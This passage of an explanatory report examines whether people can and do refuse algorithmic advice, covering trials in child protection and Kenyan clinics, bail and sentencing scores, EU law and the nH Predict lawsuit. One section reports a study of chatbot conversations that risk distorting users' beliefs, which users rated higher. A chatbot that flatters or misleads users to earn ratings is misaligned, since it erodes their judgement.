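The score affected some decisions more directly. Teams investigated Black children with low scores more often than other children with low scores when they could not see the score, but at similar rates when they could. Grimon and Mills found no measurable increase in harm when teams had the score.

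The teams also used their discretion well. Among children with high scores, they identified many who were in little danger, so a rule requiring an investigation above some score would probably not have helped. Grimon and Mills estimated the best results the algorithm could have achieved alone, and the teams with the score did at least as well. That estimate is imprecise, however, and a 29% drop in injuries is a remarkably large effect for a score that the teams could ignore.

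A second trial also suggests that such scores can help, though perhaps in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When supervisors received a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk were more likely to get services or go into foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

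Here the score did direct more help to the children it rated most at risk. A drop in later reports is also weaker evidence of safety than a drop in injuries, because moving a child into foster care changes who can report a problem. Both trials indicate that a score can be useful when people are free to ignore it, but not whether agencies should encourage staff to act on it or to use it as a summary of the file.

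### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Language models can comment on a clinician's notes as well as give a score. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested such a tool in 16 Kenyan clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often can't consult a senior colleague, provide most primary care there. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to analyse what an officer typed into the patient's record and automatically suggested diagnoses and treatments. The officer could accept, change or ignore them.

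The trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Agweyu and colleagues randomised the officers rather than the patients, because an officer who learned something from the tool in one consultation would still know it in the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

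After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. But the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial doesn't establish that patients benefited.

Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and judged that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is fair if it refers to those judgements, but better records do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that an earlier study of about 40,000 consultations in the same network (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025)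 also linked the tool to better records and fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in that study.

The tool showed a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate. They rated 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| Response to a red alert | Share of consultations |
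|---|---|
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed part of it | 57.3% |
| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |

The officers plainly felt free to refuse the advice, but the experts thought their responses were justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if the experts disapproved of every refusal and every case of full agreement, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses must have come from officers who followed part of the advice. In many consultations, the problem was probably that the officer accepted one sensible suggestion and left out another, which counting overrides would not reveal.

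The tool might have helped patients more if officers had followed its good advice more often. It might also help more in places without the regular audits and peer review that these clinics already had. And some benefits could take longer than 14 days to appear.

### Why the results differed

The trials differed in what the AI did and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Trial | Model of authority | Comparison | Main result |
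|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Augmentation | A different score | No clear effect on admission |
| Bail | Augmentation | Judge alone | More agreement, no clear gain in accuracy |
| MASAI | Substitution for most second readings, augmentation for the rest | Two radiologists | More cancers found with much less work |
| Child protection (two trials) | Augmentation | Staff alone | Fewer injuries in one, fewer later reports in the other |
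| Kenyan clinics | Augmentation | Officer alone | Better records, no clear effect on treatment failure |

None of the trials had a group in which AI made every decision, so they can show that augmentation is better than an unaided person but provide much less evidence on whether it is better than full substitution. The calculations for bail and child protection both favour keeping a person involved, but they concern fairly simple scores based on past records, which can easily leave out something a judge or social worker knows.

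The AI seems to have helped most where it saved people scarce time. The first child-protection score used only records the teams could already see, but the teams had only minutes to go through them. Sweden is short of radiologists, and the system let them skip readings that were unlikely to find anything. The bail assessment also summarised facts about a person's past, but a judge may be able to take in someone's age and criminal history quickly without it.

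Some of the differences may also be statistical. The adjusted reduction in treatment failure in Kenya was 23%, close to the 29% reduction in injuries in the first child-protection trial. But treatment failure affected only about one patient in 50, while the injury figures imply that about one child in five would have been hospitalised without the score. Detecting a change in a rare outcome takes far more people. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospitalisations would have required more than 100,000 patients.

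What staff know about the system may also matter. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial had helped design their tool and knew what information the score included and left out. That would make it easier to recognise when a caller had said something the score didn't cover. The Kenyan officers received advice from a general-purpose language model, and it is much harder to know why such a model makes a particular suggestion. Neither trial randomly varied what staff knew about the system, so this is a guess, but an agency could test it cheaply by explaining the score's inputs to half of its teams.

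## Records of what people do with AI advice in practice

Few organisations that use AI advice run a randomised trial, but many record what the system recommended, what the person decided and sometimes what happened next. These records can cover tens of thousands of decisions, but they are harder to interpret than a trial because people choose which recommendations to reject, and those cases differ from the rest.

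### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large American city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scores this risk, mostly from the defendant's age and criminal history, and recommends release or detention. The 62 judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

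A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. The simple override test doesn't separate a judge's leniency from her skill, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

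Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct by 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it by 13%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% suggests that 14% of the whole group would commit misconduct. Angelova and colleagues made estimates like this for a range of scores.

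An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Without the extended lines, the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The lines also lead to an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, which is lower than the 15.9% rate among the 83% whom the judges did release. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct if released, which strangely implies that the judges were detaining people who were safer than average.

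That is surprising, but the main result doesn't depend on extending the lines very far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse, whatever the remaining defendants would have done. (The judge in the Dane County trial compared better with the formula there, partly because that formula was harsher than the judge, a difference this method removes.)

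### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues found that they were also fairer. To study how such judges differed from the rest, the researchers divided all 62 judges into a stronger and a weaker group. They put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so some judges in the stronger group may have been no better than the algorithm.

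The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. When Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those inputs, the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore probably came from how the judges used information that the algorithm left out.

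The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were also easier to distract. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

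The stronger judges required cash bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. This makes it harder to say how much better they predicted misconduct. If treatment helps prevent misconduct, these judges may have reduced it through the conditions they set as well as by choosing whom to release.

Judges' records were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of the period after allowing for noise. A court could therefore, in principle, let only the stronger judges override the algorithm. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the stronger ones reliably, so the court would probably take discretion away from some of them by mistake.

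### Overrides that serve another purpose

The bail judges had only one permitted goal, but sentencing judges may also consider how much a defendant deserves to be punished. In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide score to identify the quarter of eligible non-violent offenders who were least likely to reoffend. Those offenders received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, or in some cases for a shorter jail term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the score influenced judges. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it.

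Still, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seemed to use the score less over time. One told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The overall incarceration rate didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Many of the overrides concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so they received higher risk scores. But judges were six or seven percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

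These overrides don't necessarily mean that judges misjudged the risk of reoffending. Courts have traditionally treated young people as less to blame, and a judge can agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but still think prison is the wrong response. However, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate in the published version of their paper that strict compliance with the score's recommendations would have reduced incarceration, because judges jailed many low-risk people for whom the score had recommended an alternative.

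The judges may also have had less defensible reasons. When leniency wasn't recommended, they were about three percentage points less likely to show it to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to those of white defendants.

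Virginia also had a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum sentence in the guidelines, but sentences became shorter overall. Judges said in interviews that they suffer more if they release someone who reoffends than if they jail someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame and so made them more willing to be lenient.

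### Recommendations and race in Kentucky

Kentucky provides better evidence that a recommendation can influence judges even if it tells them nothing new about risk. The state has used an algorithm to score defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, the state began to recommend against cash bail when the predicted risk was low enough. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without this recommendation and found that it increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The predictions had not changed, so judges probably became more lenient because the recommendation made leniency less risky for them.

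Albright reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took the label "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. An earlier brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge in Kentucky overruled the default about two thirds of the time. Judges were clearly able to refuse the recommendations, and their refusals widened the racial gap in detention.

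### Child-welfare staff who caught errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score for each family when they decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. In a study that Lee and colleagues summarise, Cheng and colleagues compared the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county would investigate. The gap would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, but it was 9% when staff decided. This doesn't establish that staff chose the right families, because a smaller gap could also result from investigating some white families needlessly or missing some Black children in danger.

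De-Arteaga and colleagues found more direct evidence of good judgement in cases where the system had displayed a wrong estimate of risk. Staff followed these scores less often than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. A miscalculated score looks like any other number, so staff were probably responding to something else they knew about the family.

People don't always notice such errors. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

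### Why discretion helped in some offices

Call screeners hear what the caller says, which a score based on past records can't include. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally took less than five minutes, so they had few chances to learn anything useful that the algorithm didn't include. More contact with defendants might have helped. Kentucky's algorithm treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court, but a manager at the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that its homeless clients do return to court with its help. A judge who knew that a defendant had this help would have a good reason to overrule the score.

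The offices also made refusal difficult in different ways. In Allegheny, staff had to persuade a supervisor to approve some overrides. Virginia's judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. The ordinary sentence was within them, so a judge could ignore a recommendation for leniency without explaining why. Requiring a reason might discourage careless overrides, but it could also deter some good ones, as the investigations in Nevada might.

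Blame probably matters too. If other judges also suffer more for a wrong release than for a wrong detention, as Virginia judges said they do, they have a motive to override advice in the harsher direction. Blame can't be the whole explanation, because call screeners also have reason to fear missing a dangerous family.

Records from other professions are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from guidelines on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

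No one has compared these offices under the same conditions, so the explanations are partly guesses. An office could test them by asking staff to record the fact behind each override and later checking whether that fact predicted anything. If a court found that judges often cited a missing telephone number and that this predicted nothing, it could tell them so without taking away their right to override the advice.

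### Losing the skill to refuse

People may also get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Doctors then used the software for some examinations and not others.

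In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software, a large drop of 60 patients per 1,000.

The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had learned to rely on the software. But the study compared two periods without a group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed. The centres were busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations instead of 795, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Unless using the software made doctors worse at finding adenomas, this suggests that lost skill wasn't the only cause.

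It also matters whether the doctors had lost skill or only attention. They were experienced specialists, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. If their attention had slipped, regular examinations without the software might restore it fairly quickly. A trainee who had always used the software might never have learned to search without it, and the study doesn't show how she would do.

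### When people ask a chatbot about their own lives

People who consult a chatbot often have the right to make the decision themselves, and no office records whether they follow the advice. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for signs of harm in users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, using a language model as the classifier to protect users' privacy. The classification covered three kinds of "disempowerment": forming false beliefs about reality, adopting value judgements that aren't one's own, and acting against one's own values. It also separated conversations that could lead to these outcomes from those with signs that the outcomes had already occurred.

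Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, though a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Signs of actual disempowerment were less common than signs of the potential for it. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little risk, while conversations about personal matters such as relationships carried more. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, which was associated with a greater risk of disempowerment.

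Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A person may like being told she is right about a quarrel with her sister, even if the chatbot has heard only her side. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise ratings could therefore make disempowerment more likely.

The estimates are sensitive to small errors because severe cases are so rare. If the language model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,600, half of the apparent cases of severe reality distortion would be false alarms. It could also have missed cases in which nothing looked wrong until the user acted. Following a chatbot closely is also not always a loss of control, since someone who asks for a message to her landlord and sends it unchanged may have got what she wanted.

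### What the records leave out

Records may misidentify who made a decision. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, court staff recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who agreed would appear to have overruled the algorithm independently, though she may have been deferring to staff. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, and similarly describes how the officers who administer risk assessments can override them. In Virginia, prosecutors could see the score while negotiating plea agreements, so a sentence recorded as the judge's may partly reflect a prosecutor's decision. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in which algorithmic tools moved discretion to less visible parts of police and court work.

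Records also can't show which recommendations people would have rejected if they had been able to. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelters or scarce transitional housing. Caseworkers used overrides to send more people to a service when places there had recently opened up. Override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the financial year.

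Pokharel and colleagues explain part of this pattern with a model in which a caseworker has a limited number of overrides. Suppose she can move only one more household into transitional housing, and two households will arrive, one after the other. The move has a 50% chance of helping each household, and the average gain when it helps is 10 points on a welfare scale. Saving the place for the second household is therefore worth five points on average. If the first would gain only four, she should accept the recommendation to leave it in a shelter even though she disagrees, and her decision would appear in the record as agreement.

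The St. Louis data didn't include a list of recommendations, so the researchers statistically inferred a standard rule from past assignments and treated departures from it as overrides. Some caseworkers counted as overriding the rule may have been following their usual practice in cases where the inferred rule was wrong.

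## Laws, lawsuits and liability

If a caseworker has one override left and saves it for someone else, the household in front of her must accept the AI's recommendation unless the law lets it demand more. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of such a right. A right to contest lets people challenge an AI decision before a human reviewer. A right to opt out lets them choose a human decision-maker from the start. A right to exclude bars machines from certain kinds of decision, whatever the people affected would prefer.

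The right to contest, the right to opt out and exclusion fit the three models of authority only roughly. Under a right to contest, the program replaces human judgement in every case that nobody challenges, and a reviewer who hears a challenge augments her judgement with the program's output. Opting out produces strict null deference, provided that the human who takes over never sees the score. Exclusion does the same for everyone, but only if it bars machine advice as well as machine decisions, because a law that only requires a human to decide leaves that person free to follow the AI every time.

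A right to contest a decision helps only people who use it. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 benefit claims. If one in eight of the people wrongly refused appeals, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, about five people get their money. A right to opt out of the program's decision avoids the need to appeal, but people must choose before they know the result. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) would have developers check whether people can switch to a human if they feel that their dignity is at risk. For someone who mainly wants the right answer, switching makes sense if she knows something unusual about her case that the program would miss. Otherwise, the human may be less accurate than the program.

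Exclusion spares people that choice. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, proposes something close to it for the courts.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that people need a good explanation of how the system reached its decision to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

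Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a company can't avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Whether Article 22 applies to a bank's decision therefore depends partly on what the reviewer does in practice, and a procedure that includes a human isn't enough to escape it.

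In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score but would not reveal how it weighted the information behind it. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

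Without this rule, the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and the agency, which did, could say that it had made no decision. The ruling places responsibility on the company that has real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

It sets no threshold for "strongly". Suppose two banks each refuse 98% of low scorers. At one, nobody reads the applicants' files. At the other, a loan officer reads every file and finds that nearly all of these applicants have debts they can't repay. The refusal rates are identical, although only the first bank has handed its judgement over to the score. A better test would be to change only the score and see whether the outcome changes, which would show that the score determined it. The admissions experiment did this by showing officers one of two scores for the same applicant.

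### Designing systems that people can refuse

Article 22 applies to decisions about a person, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier, to the design of the system. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly and stop them. Overseers must also be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

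Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations for humans to act on.

This comes close to making augmentation with refusal a legal requirement, but it covers only part of what a usable refusal requires. Article 14 requires that a refusal can take effect and that the reviewer gets some of the information she needs. Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects a reviewer whose refusals annoy her manager. Knowing about automation bias is also not enough for her to identify which of today's 60 recommendations is wrong.

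Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that treating human oversight as a generic safeguard hides differences in the role that laws give the human. He distinguishes between laws that make the human a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly seems to describe an operator, who can switch the machine off. A loan applicant needs a final decision-maker who has considered her case and can change the result.

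The Act is stricter in a few places. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The Act also bans systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether someone will commit a crime. The ban is narrow, since AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

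The ban already applies. Article 14's duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A warning label for judges

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so defendants have had to rely on older constitutional rights. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS, the risk-assessment tool, had identified him as a high risk to the community, and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because the tool's maker kept its method secret, so he couldn't challenge its accuracy. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him.

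In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges, among other things, that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data and that some studies have raised concerns about how it treats minorities.

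The court accepted the sentence partly because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Loomis had no way to test this, and the judge may have been mistaken, just as a doctor who has seen an AI's estimate may wrongly believe that she relied only on her own judgment. The score was unnecessary if the judge was right, but if it did influence him, only a judge who had never seen it could have corrected the error.

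The warning is similarly weak because it gives judges reasons to doubt every score but doesn't help them identify the bad ones. A defendant can check whether COMPAS has the right facts about him and catch errors such as someone else's conviction, but he can't find out how much a correct fact counted against him.

### Who decides when care ends?

A case now before a federal court in Minnesota raises the question of who really made a decision. It concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The program comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which uses it for people on Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

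Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. It says the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff would have had almost no discretion if a target like that applied to each patient. If it applied to the average over many patients, it would have worked much like the St. Louis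 caseworker's budget, because staff could have kept some patients longer by sending others home sooner.

UnitedHealth denies all this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they review each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It describes the program as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment before a patient leaves.

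Even on this account, nH Predict could affect who gets care. Coordinators use it to help set when they review whether a patient still needs to stay, although the company says the schedule depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the program predicts a 14-day stay for one and a 21-day stay for the other. If coordinators review each patient on the predicted date, the first could face a denial a week earlier, even if the physician who issues it has never seen a prediction.

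### The 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and news reports often repeat the figure. It refers to the patients' claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed when someone appeals. It leaves out denials that nobody appealed, which may be sounder because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. It also leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved. A reversal can also follow from new medical records.

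The complaint adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023. If patients appeal 120 of 1,000 denials and win 108 times, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 10.8%, if the 880 denials they didn't appeal were all correct, to 98.8%, if those were all wrong.

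According to the newsletter, which is critical of the industry, federal investigators found that plans overturned 97% of appealed denials of nursing-facility stays that naviHealth had processed. If a company's own reviewers reverse nearly every decision they reconsider, the first review can't have been very thorough in those cases, whether software or a physician was responsible.

### What the court has decided so far

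No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's appeals process.

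The case therefore depends on what the insurer promised, and an insurer that had promised less might have faced no contract claim. The case won't resolve whether an algorithm should ever decide how long someone stays in a nursing facility.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could show how nH Predict works in practice. This includes documents on whether the company designed the program to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who make care recommendations, and what its internal AI review board did. The company can withhold the source code and underlying data. That seems sensible, because an employee's performance review, unlike the source code, might show whether she was afraid to disagree with a prediction.

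The order also mentions a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the program caused the increase, since naviHealth brought new staff and procedures at the same time. The judge expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

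UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not yet certified a class, a step that would let the named patients sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients had until the end of December 2026 to request certification, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 2027. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) has since extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come later.

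Other insurers face similar suits. In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed part of a case against Humana, which also used naviHealth, to go ahead. In October 2026, patients suing Cigna asked a California court to certify a class of 3 million (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Their complaint concerns a different system that allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second, which would mean that a physician formally made every decision.

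### Laws that reserve denials for physicians

Two states have tried to rule out signatures of that kind. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so, after considering the patient's history and her doctor's recommendation. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation.

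Both laws require a physician only for refusals, so software can still approve care on its own. This makes sense if wrongly refusing care does much more harm than wrongly paying for it, and it saves physicians' time for cases in which a patient could lose something. But the laws give patients no protection if the physician signs off on the software's refusals without examining them.

"Not solely" is a weak test by itself, because a director who glances at the patient's age before accepting the recommendation would pass it. Arizona's demand for individual review and independent judgement is stronger, but somebody has to enforce it. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica investigation that found Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. At ten minutes each, reviewing that many claims would take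 about 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full-time for those two months. A regulator could compare the number of denials with the number of physicians on the payroll to help assess whether claims were individually reviewed.

Proving what happened in a single case is harder. Knight, writing for the vendor CureIS Healthcare, says that most insurers can produce a log showing that someone looked at a denial, but far fewer can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation that the reviewer saw. CureIS has an interest in making this claim, but the point matters for any right to contest a decision, because a patient can't show that a reviewer ignored her medical history if nobody knows whether it was on the screen.

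Neither law would necessarily have helped Lokken, even if he had lived in one of those states, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. The court dismissed most of his estate's claims for the same reason. Medicare's own rules require a qualified professional to review denials of this kind, but the surviving claims are based on the insurer's contract.

### The price of disagreeing

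Liability law can discourage doctors from rejecting an AI system's advice even where a statute protects their right to do so. A doctor is usually negligent if she falls short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. As more of her colleagues follow the system, ignoring it starts to look like a departure from normal practice, and a patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of what it advised.

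How the doctor worked may also affect liability. In a mock-jury study published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 people considered a case against a radiologist who had used AI. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Mock jurors know that nobody will pay damages, so the gap is more informative than the exact percentages. It suggests that visible extra effort gives a doctor some protection.

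Extra effort takes time, and much of AI's benefit in the Swedish screening trial was saving radiologists' time. A hospital worried about lawsuits might ask for a second reading when a radiologist disagrees with the system but not when she agrees, which would make agreeing quicker as well as safer.

A doctor's risk of being sued can also lead her to make decisions that are worse for patients. Suppose an AI system marks 1,000 spots on scans, and a radiologist correctly thinks that each has a 3% chance of being cancer. If missing a cancer does nine times as much harm as a needless follow-up test, a test is worthwhile only when the chance of cancer is above 10%, so she should dismiss all the spots. But a patient may sue her for missing a cancer that the system had marked, while hardly anyone sues over an extra test. If a miss is 99 times as bad for her as a needless test, she will order a test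 whenever the chance is above 1%. Counting each needless test as one unit of harm, testing all 1,000 spots finds 30 cancers but causes 970 units of harm, while dismissing them all would cause 270 units through missed cancers.

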